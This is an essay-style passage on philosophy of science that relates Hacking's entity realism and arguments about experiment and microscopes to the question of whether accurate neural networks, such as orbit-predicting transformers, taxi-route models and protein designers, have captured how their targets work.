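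More lenient accounts of representation drop any special relation between model and target, and require only that people can justify the conclusions they draw. In a version by Khalifa, Millson and Risjord that Kieval examines, scientists must derive a conclusion from the model, interpret the model's elements using what they know about the target, show that the model can answer their question, justify their measurements, and have no evidence that undermines the conclusion. Kieval finds that generic networks don't meet these requirements because nobody interprets their elements. They would qualify under a still more lenient account that accepted any practice of using one thing to draw conclusions about another, but Kieval fears that this would make the idea of representation trivial.

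Like Duede, he doubts that methods for examining a network's interior fill the gap, because they may help scientists explain the network without helping them reason about the target.

Kieval's solution is to build theory into the network's architecture. Designers can use what they know about the target to restrict what the network can learn, which gives them some reason to think it has picked up real structure. He calls this indirect characterisation. Termine and colleagues stress how little theory engineers need to build a network. This is compatible with Kieval's view, because a network can be accurate even if no one is justified in treating it as a representation.

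Kieval's own example, the rule about the sides of triangles built into AlphaFold2, is less helpful than it seems because the rule holds for any three points in space, whether or not they belong to a protein. It helps the network avoid impossible shapes, but it contains no information about how proteins fold. The humidity formula would be a better example because it concerns the quantity that the model is supposed to measure. Kieval also describes the support from theory as stronger or weaker, which suggests a scale rather than a sharp line between networks that represent and networks that do not.

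### Exploration and artefacts

Scientists sometimes use a network before settling what its target is. In *Exploration Before Representation*, Motesharei (2026) argues that researchers often use models first to explore what might be possible and leave questions of representation until later. He would judge such models by their robustness, calibration and investigative yield, meaning how much they contribute to later research.

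Philosophers known as artefactualists, such as Tarja Knuuttila, take a similar view of scientific models in general. They regard models as artefacts that people learn from by building and using them, and doubt that accurate representation explains what people learn. Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, tries to reconcile artefactualism with representational accounts of models. He points out that supporters of those accounts can accept that some models have no target and that many are inaccurate. On Frigg and Nguyen's account, which he defends, a model also has to make certain properties stand out, as a swatch in a curtain shop draws attention to its colour and fabric but not to its country of origin. How people build a model therefore affects what they can learn from it.

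Sartori mentions space shuttle reports in which information about the risk of an explosion was almost impossible to notice among so much other data. A network's weights may be like those reports. Even if they contain something true about a disease, they do not make it stand out.

Investigative yield is a sensible measure of a tool, but a high yield is weak evidence that the tool is right about anything. The concept of the ether helped Maxwell develop his theory of electromagnetism, even though the ether does not exist. Yield also depends on the people who follow up a model's suggestions, so it matters what their experiments test.

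### A cue for flies

*Simulated Flies* (2026), an ethnographic essay from the research institute Data & Society, follows a computational biologist given the pseudonym Rachel. Her lab trains networks to predict a fruit fly's next movement from its recent movements and a few coarse signals about what it sees, what it touches, where it is and how its body is moving. By making one prediction after another, a network can generate a simulated fly that walks and courts.

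High accuracy means little for models of fly behavior. A model that repeats the last frame of the video can get 99% of the signal right, because flies change little from one frame to the next. The remaining 1% may include the moments that interest biologists, such as the start of a chase. Rachel rates her confidence that researchers know how to collect the data at 95 out of 100. She gives 50 for training models that behave like flies, 10 for working out what the models get right and how, and 5 each for turning the results into hypotheses and designing experiments to test them.

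Rachel's aim is to find a cue the model relies on, change that cue for real flies, and see whether their behaviour shifts as predicted. The essay presents this as a goal and reports no result. Suppose that simulated flies give up a chase when the other fly looks smaller than a certain size. Researchers could show real flies a moving dot and vary its size. If the flies gave up at about the predicted size, this would be good evidence that apparent size affects chasing in flies, and that the model had been a useful guide. It would not show that the network processes the cue as a fly's brain does. If biologists had already expected the result, it would also be little evidence of the model's usefulness.

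A negative result would be harder to interpret. The network might have relied on size only because size usually correlates with something else, such as the other fly's speed, or real flies might not treat a dot as a fly. The set-up of a test can also make the model appear to fail. In one clip, a simulated fly passes straight through a live one, but Rachel points out that the live flies could not perceive the simulated one and so could not react to it.

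### Proteins that bind

Researchers have already run an experiment of this kind with proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced laboratory tests of proteins designed with a general-purpose AI model. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs and detected binding in 35, or 10.9%. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), gives the successes for each target as 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1, so about half came from a single target.

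An arbitrary small protein would very rarely bind to a chosen target, so 35 successes are strong evidence that the design process as a whole uses real information about binding. They do not show how much of that information came from GPT-6.2. To find out, researchers could give the same specialised models shapes from another source and compare the success rates. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design system, reported a success rate of 19%, but that was in a separate set of experiments.

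A second round tested new sequences for existing antibodies. 凤凰网 reports successful binding for 128 of 182 redesigned sequences (70%) for the binding loops of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and for 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of therapeutic antibodies (66%). These rates are much higher than 10.9%, but this task started from antibodies that already worked. A fair test of the model's contribution would compare its changes with random changes to the same parts of the antibodies.

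An instrumentalist can be content with one success in nine, because a laboratory looking for a drug needs only a few good candidates. It still has to test them for specificity, stability, biological activity and safety, as oaoage notes. A realist who wants to infer that GPT-6.2 has captured the physics of binding must also explain the 287 designs for which Onava detected no binding. The experiment could not settle whether the model has captured that physics, because Onava made and handled proteins and did not manipulate the model's internals. If using something to produce effects is a reason to believe in it, as Hacking held, these tests give a reason to believe in the proteins but not in any representation inside GPT-6.2.

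## Hacking on representing and intervening

The idea that using something can be a reason to believe in it comes from Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983), which distinguishes two kinds of realism. Realists about theories hold that theories aim at the truth and sometimes get close to it. Realists about entities hold that the things a theory mentions, such as electrons, exist. Hacking was a realist about electrons but not about theories of electrons, a position philosophers call entity realism.

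Sankey (2012), in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, describes entity realism as a retreat from believing that theories are true to believing only that the things they describe are real. This position is attractive because physicists have changed their theory of the electron several times since 1897. A realist who believed only that electrons exist would have avoided the repeated errors of one who believed each theory in turn.

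### Experiment and representation

Hacking thought that philosophers had concentrated on theories and neglected experiment. In *Experiment* (1983), the chapter that opens the second half of *Representing and Intervening*, he finds this odd because "experimental method" was once another name for scientific method. The historian Peter Galison (1986) agrees in his review, and says that when philosophers did discuss experiments, they often reduced them to reading dials, leaving out the work of designing an instrument, testing it and deciding how to process the data. Simons and Vagelli, in *Were experiments ever neglected?*, have since re-examined the claim that nobody studied experiment philosophically before the 1980s.

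Hacking also held that debates about realism are always inconclusive at the level of representation. One reason is that scientists can represent the same facts in several ways, an idea he traces to Heinrich Hertz's mechanics of 1894. Hilary Putnam gives an example in his review of the book for the London Review of Books. Einstein explained gravity by the curvature of space-time, but a textbook by Steven Weinberg presents the theory using a field instead of curvature. If the two versions translate into each other completely, they make the same predictions, so no observation can favour either.

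Observation can still decide between many theories, since most rivals make different predictions. Rutherford's inference from the scattering of alpha particles, for example, counted against the plum pudding model. Putnam doesn't think equivalent versions are a problem for truth either, because he would call both correct if either is. Hacking concluded instead that philosophers should look at what scientists do as well as what they say.

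### The niobium ball

Hacking says he gave no serious thought to realism until a friend told him about an experiment to find free quarks, particles whose charge is one or two thirds of an electron's. The experimenters gradually changed the charge on a tiny ball of niobium and watched for the point at which it passed from positive to negative. An ordinary ball's charge is a whole number of electron charges. If it starts at +2 and gains one electron at a time, it goes through +1, 0 and −1. If the ball also contains a quark with a charge of +⅓, the same steps take it from +2⅓ through +1⅓ and +⅓ to −⅔, so it is never neutral.

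The experimenters sprayed the ball with electrons to lower its charge and with positrons, which are like electrons but positively charged, to raise it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". The Stanford group went on to report fractional charges, which later searches failed to confirm, but this gave nobody a reason to doubt that the electrons were real.

### PEGGY II

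The most detailed case in the book is PEGGY II, a device that supplied polarised electrons to the Stanford accelerator in the 1970s. An electron has a property called spin, which can point along its direction of travel or against it. Physicists call the first case right-handed and the second left-handed. A beam is polarised when it contains more of one kind than the other. The mirror image of a right-handed electron is left-handed, so physicists can fire each kind at a target to test whether a force treats an event and its mirror image alike. A force that treats them differently violates parity.

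Electrons scatter mainly because of the electromagnetic force, which respects parity. The weak force, which is responsible for some radioactive decay, also plays a small part. The Stanford physicists wanted to know whether it violates parity even when it leaves the particles' charges unchanged, an interaction known as a weak neutral current. They fired equal numbers of right-handed and left-handed electrons and compared the numbers that scattered, $N_R$ and $N_L$:

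$$A = \frac{N_R - N_L}{N_R + N_L}$$

The physicists were looking for an effect of about one part in 10,000. The counts vary by chance, and with $N$ scattered electrons the chance variation in $A$ is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a million electrons that is one part in 1,000, ten times the effect. To reduce the variation to a tenth of the effect, they needed about ten billion electrons.

An earlier source at Stanford, called PEGGY, produced strongly polarised electrons from lithium atoms, but too few of them. According to NIST, the US standards institute, physicists could not do most experiments of this kind until they turned to gallium arsenide, because their beams were too weak or poorly polarised. Slides from Jefferson Lab, another accelerator laboratory, credit Ed Garwin with proposing the material. He knew in 1974 that circularly polarised light excites polarised electrons inside the crystal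 and that a coating of caesium and oxygen lets them escape. Ideally, the light excites three electrons with one spin for every one with the other, which gives a polarisation of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 50%. Reversing the polarisation of the light reverses the spins, so the physicists could switch between the two beams without changing anything else.

In 1978 physicists found that left-handed electrons scattered slightly more often than right-handed ones. They took the existence of electrons for granted and used them to study the weak force, relying on the electron's charge to accelerate the beam and on its spin to tell the two kinds apart. Nobody had yet detected the particle thought to carry the force in these interactions, and Hacking did not extend his realism about electrons to it.

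### The criterion

Hacking's criterion is stricter than his slogan about spraying. He says we can be sure that electrons are real when we regularly build new kinds of device that exploit what we know about their causal powers "to interfere in other more hypothetical parts of nature", and the devices work often enough. Detecting or affecting an entity is therefore not sufficient. In the last chapter, *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983), Hacking recalls that J. J. Thomson measured the mass of electrons almost as soon as he discovered them in 1897. Thomson was interacting with electrons but not yet using them to study something else. For Hacking, electrons stopped being hypothetical once physicists could systematically use them in this way.

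Using an entity in this way requires some true beliefs about it, which Hacking calls "home truths". Boaz Miller's *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* gives the electron's mass, charge and spin as examples. Physicists need not agree about the rest. Hacking observes that members of the same team may hold incompatible accounts of the electron, because each uses electrons for a different part of the experiment and a model that is good for one calculation may be poor for another.

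For example, a physicist needs quantum mechanics, in which an electron spreads through the crystal like a wave, to explain why PEGGY II's crystal releases polarised electrons. An engineer steering the beam can treat each electron as a tiny charged ball on a definite path. The two descriptions cannot both be completely true. A realist about theories will answer that the second is just an approximation to the first, because quantum mechanics explains why the simpler picture works in an accelerator. That is a fair reply, but the team can rely on electrons before anyone settles which account is true, which is what Hacking's argument requires.

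### Microscopes

Most things that scientists study never become tools in this sense. Hacking's *Microscopes* gives different grounds for believing in some of them. His example is the small dots, called dense bodies, that show up in blood platelets under an electron microscope. They might be part of the cell or artefacts produced by the instrument. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artefacts. Researchers mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then stained the slices with a fluorescent dye and looked at them again with a light microscope, using the letters to find the same spots. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes Skaer knew that they were not artefacts.

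Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes produced the same false pattern. If a square has 100 places where a dot could appear and each image shows ten dots, two random patterns would match about once in 17 trillion tries. This calculation assumes that the two images share no source of error, but they came from the same slices, so damage from cutting or preserving a slice could appear in both. The agreement still shows that the electron microscope did not create the dots, which is all Hacking infers from it.

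The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* considers the objection that we know the instruments are different only through a theory of light. It concludes that the argument survives, but adds that some experiments can use only one type of apparatus. Part of Hacking's answer is that people learn to see with a microscope by doing things under it. A biologist can push a glass needle through a cell wall and watch the injected fluid come out. He also thinks that users need little theory. Chemists believed that one type of microscope showed the shadows of large molecules. They kept trusting its images after learning that diffraction, the bending of waves around an object, produced them.

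Van Fraassen denies that we observe anything through a microscope. He says an astronaut could go and look at Jupiter's moons, but nobody could shrink enough to look at a platelet. Hacking replies that people can shrink the thing they look at. To make the metal grids, manufacturers draw a large lettered grid in ink, reduce it photographically and deposit metal on the result. A dozen kinds of microscope then show the same letters. To doubt that the tiny grid has this shape, we would have to suppose that the shrinking had failed and that a dozen unrelated processes all wrongly showed the original pattern.

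This argument is strong for grids but less secure for cells, because nobody drew the dense bodies beforehand and many cells are transparent until a biologist adds dye, which can damage them. Hacking recalls that in the 1860s microscopists seriously debated whether certain globules belonged to living matter, and the globules turned out to be artefacts. He says that agreement between instruments gives an excellent but not conclusive reason for belief.

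### Creating phenomena

Hacking held that many phenomena in physics, by which he meant regular effects worth noticing, did not exist in a pure state anywhere until someone built an apparatus to produce them. One of his examples is the Hall effect, which Edwin Hall discovered in 1879. When a current runs along a metal strip in a magnetic field, the field pushes the moving charges towards one edge, and a voltage appears across the strip. Currents and magnetic fields occur together in nature, but Hacking thought the effect occurs by itself only where an apparatus isolates it. He adds that experimenters seldom just repeat an experiment, but improve it until the effect appears reliably.

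In *Did Hacking Convert?*, Iseda quotes a later remark in which Hacking says he thought of the photoelectric effect as created, but not electrons. On this view, physicists create the arrangement that makes the effect appear, but they don't make up the electrons, which were already there. Fjelland and Strand note that Hacking later studied how science can create new kinds of people, but electrons, unlike people, do not respond to being classified.

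### Hacking and Vaihinger on the atom

In his summary, Hacking describes anti-realism about entities as the view that they are at best "useful intellectual fictions". Vaihinger took this view of the atom. Yet both philosophers think that an idea can be useful for thinking without being true. Hacking writes that the power to explain "carries little warrant of truth", and he dismisses explanatory success as whatever makes our minds feel good.

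Vaihinger and Hacking disagree about what follows from a contradictory concept. Vaihinger thought that atoms could not exist because the idea of an atom without size contradicted itself. Hacking expects physicists to have conflicting models of the same entity, so for him a contradiction counts against a model but does not settle whether the entity exists. He can agree with Vaihinger that a particular model of the atom is a useful falsehood without being a fictionalist about atoms.

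Vaihinger and Hacking also have different kinds of usefulness in mind. A fiction in Vaihinger's sense, such as the point-sized earth, only has to help someone reason. Hacking calls electrons instruments "not for thinking but for doing". The idea of an electron, however useful, would not change the charge on a niobium ball if nothing with the electron's charge reached the ball.

Miller quotes Hacking's remark that anti-realism about atoms was "very sensible" a century earlier, when the evidence was indirect. Hacking would therefore have had little quarrel with Vaihinger's position in 1876, but it is harder to excuse in 1911. By then, Geiger and Marsden had used alpha particles, which are the nuclei of helium atoms, as tools to investigate the unknown interior of gold atoms. By Hacking's criterion, this is the right sort of evidence for realism about atoms, though a single set of experiments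 falls short of the regular success he requires.

### From use to existence

It is harder to say why successful use should justify belief. Hacking denies that he infers that electrons exist from the success of the instruments. He says this gets the order wrong, because physicists already rely on electrons when they design an instrument. Reiner and Pierson (1995) reply that his argument still depends on inference to the best explanation, which concludes that a claim is true because it would best explain the facts, and that his argument is therefore as weak as others for realism.

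They are right that some inference is needed. A physicist may take electrons for granted, but a philosopher who asks whether the physicist is right to do so has to give a reason, and the obvious one is that the devices work. Miller considers another reading, on which experimenters cannot help treating electrons as real and so must believe in them. He points out that religious people may be unable to practise their religion without believing in God, but it does not follow that everyone else must believe. He thinks Hacking's case can be read as a version of the no-miracles argument, restricted to an especially impressive kind of success.

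Putnam compares Hacking to Samuel Johnson, who kicked a stone to refute the philosopher George Berkeley. Berkeley held that the world consists of minds and their perceptions, but he never denied that there were stones or that people could kick them. Johnson's kick therefore begged the question, and Putnam cannot see why spraying electrons does any better. He adds that "what we manipulate does not carry its own description". A physicist can describe the same action as changing an electromagnetic field or, without mentioning a field, as exerting a force on distant matter.

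The history of heat shows the force of this objection. In the early nineteenth century, many engineers thought of heat as a fluid called caloric. An engineer might have said that he used caloric to drive a piston, and the engine would have worked, although there is no such fluid. Hacking's best reply is that his criterion requires devices that exploit an entity's well-understood causal properties. Caloric was supposed to be impossible to create or destroy, but friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. Any device that relied on a fixed supply of caloric would therefore have failed, whereas many devices that rely on the properties physicists attribute to electrons work. The reply does less to settle whether fields exist, because both of Putnam's descriptions of the experiment predict the same results.

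### How much theory experimenters need

David Resnik argues that nobody can reasonably claim to use an electron as a tool without evidence that electrons explain something. In the niobium experiment, even telling that the spraying worked takes considerable background knowledge. Reiner and Pierson add that each success is a single event. Concluding that one kind of thing was responsible, rather than two or a thousand, requires a further inference.

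Hacking can accept that experimenters need some theory, because home truths are general claims about electrons. But it is not clear which claims count as home truths. Claims about charge may count, since people can see a charged ball move. Spin, however, is a concept from quantum theory, and the designers of PEGGY II also had to know which electron states light can excite in gallium arsenide. Anyone who believes in electrons because of PEGGY II should probably believe at least that much quantum theory too. Entity realism therefore depends more on theory than Hacking suggests, though it does not commit anyone to a complete theory of the electron.

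Margaret Morrison describes physicists who manipulated quarks to study charm, a property of certain particles, before they were convinced that quarks were real. They came to believe in both quarks and charm only when the results fitted together. Miller suggests that Hacking could exclude such cases by requiring independent evidence that the equipment works. But then it is unclear why Hacking's argument needs a physics laboratory, since an old television set also sprays electrons to form its picture, and anti-realists have a standard account of why televisions work.

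### Holes

Axel Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, argues that the criterion admits things that do not exist. His main example is the hole in a semiconductor, a crystal in which electrons fill nearly all of a certain set of states. If an electron is missing, a neighbour can move into the gap and leave a new gap behind it. Similarly, if the left-hand seat in a row is empty and each person in turn moves one seat to the left, the empty place moves to the right. Because the missing electron was negative, a hole behaves like a particle with a positive charge.

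In 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were trying to amplify a current with a semiconductor. They succeeded only when they reversed the voltage they had expected to use, as though they were injecting positive particles. The effect was reliable and gave them the transistor. Gelfert says that they had in effect sprayed holes into the crystal, but that only electrons were moving in it.

A defender of Hacking could reply that the transistor does not meet the full criterion, because amplifying a current is not investigating a more hypothetical part of nature. This reply does not work for excitons, which physicists often picture as an electron bound to a hole. Gelfert regards excitons as no more real than holes, yet researchers use them in spectroscopy, the study of materials through the light they absorb or emit.

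Holes may be better described as real but not as particles. Describing how one hole moves takes far less information than describing how every electron moves, so a hole would count as a real pattern by Dennett's standard. Gelfert accepts that the causal powers of such quasi-particles are real, and denies only that they belong to anything beyond the electrons and the crystal. If so, Bardeen and Brattain's success was good evidence that something in the crystal behaved like a positive charge, but it did not show whether this was a single particle or the combined behaviour of many. Physicists needed a theory of solids to answer that question for holes, and the same question arises when researchers manipulate patterns inside neural networks.

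### Where nobody can intervene

Galison objects that Hacking's criterion is too strict. In 1932, Carl Anderson photographed a positron passing through a lead plate in a cloud chamber. Dozens of laboratories soon repeated his experiment, but they could not produce positrons at will, and many years passed before anyone used positrons to explore anything else. By Hacking's criterion, Anderson's evidence should have left physicists less than fully convinced. In 1983, physicists almost unanimously accepted the Z particle, which carries the weak force in experiments like Stanford's, on the evidence of a handful of events that computers had helped them pick out from a mass of data.

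Hacking's defenders can reply that manipulation is sufficient but not necessary for belief. Robert Nola takes this view, and it fits the chapter on microscopes, where Hacking accepts dense bodies that nobody has used as tools. In *Extragalactic Reality* (1989), however, Hacking grants that his experimental argument cannot apply to distant galaxies and that there might be other grounds for realism about them, yet still argues for anti-realism in astrophysics.

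His example is gravitational lensing. A massive galaxy bends the light that passes it, so an observer on Earth may see two images of one bright object behind it. In 1979, astronomers proposed this explanation for a pair of quasars, which are extremely bright and distant sources of light. Hacking said he was "very disinclined" to say that anyone can observe such a lens.

Hacking's argument about microscopes partly helps astronomers. They have observed this pair in visible light, infrared and radio waves, so the two images are very unlikely to be artefacts of one telescope. But two separate quasars would also appear in every kind of telescope, so the agreement does not show that a lens is responsible. In *Extragalactic Reality Revisited*, Allzén asks whether other forms of entity realism would allow belief in black holes. One is Nancy Cartwright's, which accepts entities whose causal properties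 are well known.

Dudley Shapere objects that Hacking tends to treat what we cannot interfere with as something we cannot use. Later astronomy supports him. Astronomers now use clusters of galaxies as lenses to magnify more distant galaxies that would otherwise be too faint to study. Like the Stanford physicists with their electrons, they use a known causal property to investigate a less certain part of nature. But the physicists could reverse the electrons' spins without changing anything else, while astronomers cannot remove a cluster to see what changes. They have to calculate its effect from a model of where its mass lies, and if the model is wrong, they may mistake its error for a feature of the more distant galaxy.

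## Does accurate prediction show that a model has captured how its target works?

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether an accurate predictor has captured how its target works, because physicists already know the answer. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later showed that a single force law accounts for these ellipses:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

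where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. An astronomer who knows only the shape and timing of an orbit can predict where the planet will be next year. It takes Newton's law to work out the path of a comet from a single push, or what the planet would do if the sun were twice as heavy.

### What an orbit leaves open

Some records of an orbit are not enough to identify the force behind it. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares Newton's law with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. In suitable units, both produce an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1. A planet that starts there, moving sideways at a speed of 1, follows the same circle at the same pace under either force, so even an endless and perfectly accurate recording of its motion could not show which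 force is acting.

A different experiment, releasing the planet from rest at a distance of 2, can distinguish the two forces. The initial acceleration is 1/4 under Newton's law and 2 under the spring-like force, and after 0.4 units of time the predicted distances differ by about 0.138. If an instrument measures distance with a typical error of 0.1, someone guessing the force from one release would be wrong about 25% of the time, but after ten releases only about 1.5% of the time.

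Most orbits are more informative than a circle. The spring-like force also produces ellipses, but the attracting body sits at their centre, not at a focus, so a good record of an elongated orbit can rule that force out. A network can still predict the orbit by continuing the curve, as Kepler could, without calculating any force.

### The orbit study

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million weights and learned to predict a planet's next position from a sequence of earlier positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

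Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics by looking at how it learned something new. A physicist who already thinks in terms of masses and distances needs few examples to see how force depends on them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on the orbits of our own planets, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force badly at the other points.

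They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of test data gave five different laws, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

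The formula on the left does not include distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues tried a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and made its predictions from the two most similar known cases. Those predictions yielded Newton's law for all five samples.

This comparison favours the simple method, because the network received only positions. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network could not infer that mass from the orbit, although the force is proportional to it. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal more about both masses, and got another nonsensical law. In the test on our own planets, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removed the dependence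 on the planet's mass. The network failed there too, so missing masses cannot fully explain its failures.

A simpler experiment suggests that such networks instead learn which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the legal moves of a counter that can move left, move right or stay put on a line of five squares, which it did without error. They then gave each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 examples to predict the label of the square where a sequence of moves ends. A network that tracked the counter's square should give the same label to any two sequences that end there. On this test the transformer scored 0.48, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. It also tended to treat different squares alike if they allowed the same moves, as the three middle squares do. Vafa and colleagues found the same tendency in networks trained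 on the board game Othello.

### Fine-tuning and probes

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed information the orbit network already had. They repeated the experiment but left the network's weights unchanged and fitted a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. On 50 sets of orbits unlike the training data, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's predictions. All the fine-tuning data came from stars of a single mass, and fine-tuning weakened the network's information about speed and distance.

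Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have captured a quantity that it had not learned before the test. Internò and colleagues studied networks that predicted simulated supernovas poorly, and linear probes recovered almost nothing about internal energy from them. Full fine-tuning still produced a correlation of 0.71, which they attribute to the network learning the quantity during the test.

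Their results are a good reason not to conclude from the orbit study that the network had no information about force. But a successful probe does not show that the network uses force to make its predictions. If $x_{t-1}$, $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ are positions at intervals of $\Delta t$, the acceleration is approximately

$$a_t \approx \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

This is a weighted sum of three positions, so for planets of a given mass, a linear probe could recover the force from any network that stored those positions precisely enough, even one that predicted the next position by continuing an ellipse.

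In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained networks that differ in just this way. They attribute part of the original failure to the 7,000 bins into which Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate, because the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to make the network less sensitive to small errors, and varied how many past positions it could use. With two positions, a probe recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999). With 100 positions, it recovered the force less well ($R^2$ of about 0.9), but a probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998.

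The equation above explains the difference. A network given two positions can extend the straight line between them, but it must then add $a_t\,\Delta t^2$, which depends on the force. A network given 100 positions can fit the whole ellipse instead. The network with the longer history also made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the network whose method resembles Kepler's over the one whose method resembles Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in conditions far from its training data.

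Later work has improved the results, but the network's force predictions still do not match Newton's law. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, fine-tuned nine versions of an orbit network to predict force and scored how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The plain network averaged 0.34. The best version, which tracked each planet's position relative to its star and had extra training on how its internal states change over time, averaged 0.54. Its score fell to 0.41 when the star was twice as heavy. These figures come from one training run per version.

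A different version made the best forecasts under ordinary conditions, with less than a third of the error of an otherwise similar network. But angular momentum, which real orbits conserve, varied more in its predicted orbits. More accurate predictions of position can therefore come with larger violations of a law that governs the motion.

### Taxi routes

An earlier experiment showed that a network can give good directions without having a coherent map. Before describing it, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that choosing a legal next move is weak evidence that a model keeps track of the game. In one imaginary game, players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it keeps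 no record of the board.

They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. A linear probe also recovered the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time.

If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations. The network scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated such routes alike. A second network, trained on random routes, scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the second network's directions, and the map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets.

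The problem showed when the networks had to handle detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal turn, the shortest-route network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly 32% of trips would have included a detour, and the network must have failed on nearly all of those. The network trained on random routes still completed 74% of trips when three-quarters of its turns were detours. Its training data covered far more ways of moving around the city, including many that a sensible driver would avoid.

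Some of the incoherence came from too little training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained a standard transformer on the random routes for six passes instead of one. It scored 0.65 for treating equivalent routes alike and completed 85% of trips with frequent detours. Also training the network to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. The reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan but still contained some false streets.

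### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general problem. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently after deployment. The test score is then no basis for choosing among them.

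Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest pneumonia patients with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. One network uses the state of the lungs to predict recovery, another uses the mark, and each predicts correctly for about 90% of held-out patients. If the hospital starts using the portable machine for everyone, the first network stays accurate, but the second predicts a poor recovery for every patient. Testing both networks on more patients before the change would not have revealed this difference.

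### Do different networks converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues argued that independently trained networks become more alike inside, even though accurate prediction leaves room for them to differ widely. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their hypothesis as the claim that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design or training data, or if one processes images and another text. A realist could argue that the best explanation of this agreement is that the networks all model the same world.

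Two networks have no matching units, so researchers compare which inputs each network represents similarly. One measure finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many are the same. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours per input on average, so sharing four would be strong agreement. Global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the similarities among all the inputs at once.

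Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the size of the networks and the number of layers compared can inflate these scores. They shuffled the inputs to estimate the score expected by chance and corrected for it. After this correction, the trend towards greater agreement in larger networks mostly disappeared on global measures but remained on nearest-neighbour measures. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the global trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best score among many layers. They regard global convergence as an open question.

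It is also hard to decide when two networks have the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that convergence can become nearly trivial if researchers ignore every difference that a linear transformation could remove. For example, if a network describes each of 1,000 inputs with 4,000 numbers, some linear transformation will usually turn those descriptions exactly into another network's descriptions of the same inputs, regardless of what either network has learned.

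Shared design also makes models agree. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. This is weaker evidence against convergence between image and text networks, because their designs may differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the networks converge to.

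Even if networks converge, they may converge on correlations in their training data. Landau and Keren warn that anyone who accepts the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlations for representation. Hacking's argument from agreement between microscopes does not help, because it requires instruments that work by unrelated processes, and these networks often learn from overlapping data. Two networks that predicted orbits by continuing ellipses would also agree, without either calculating a force.

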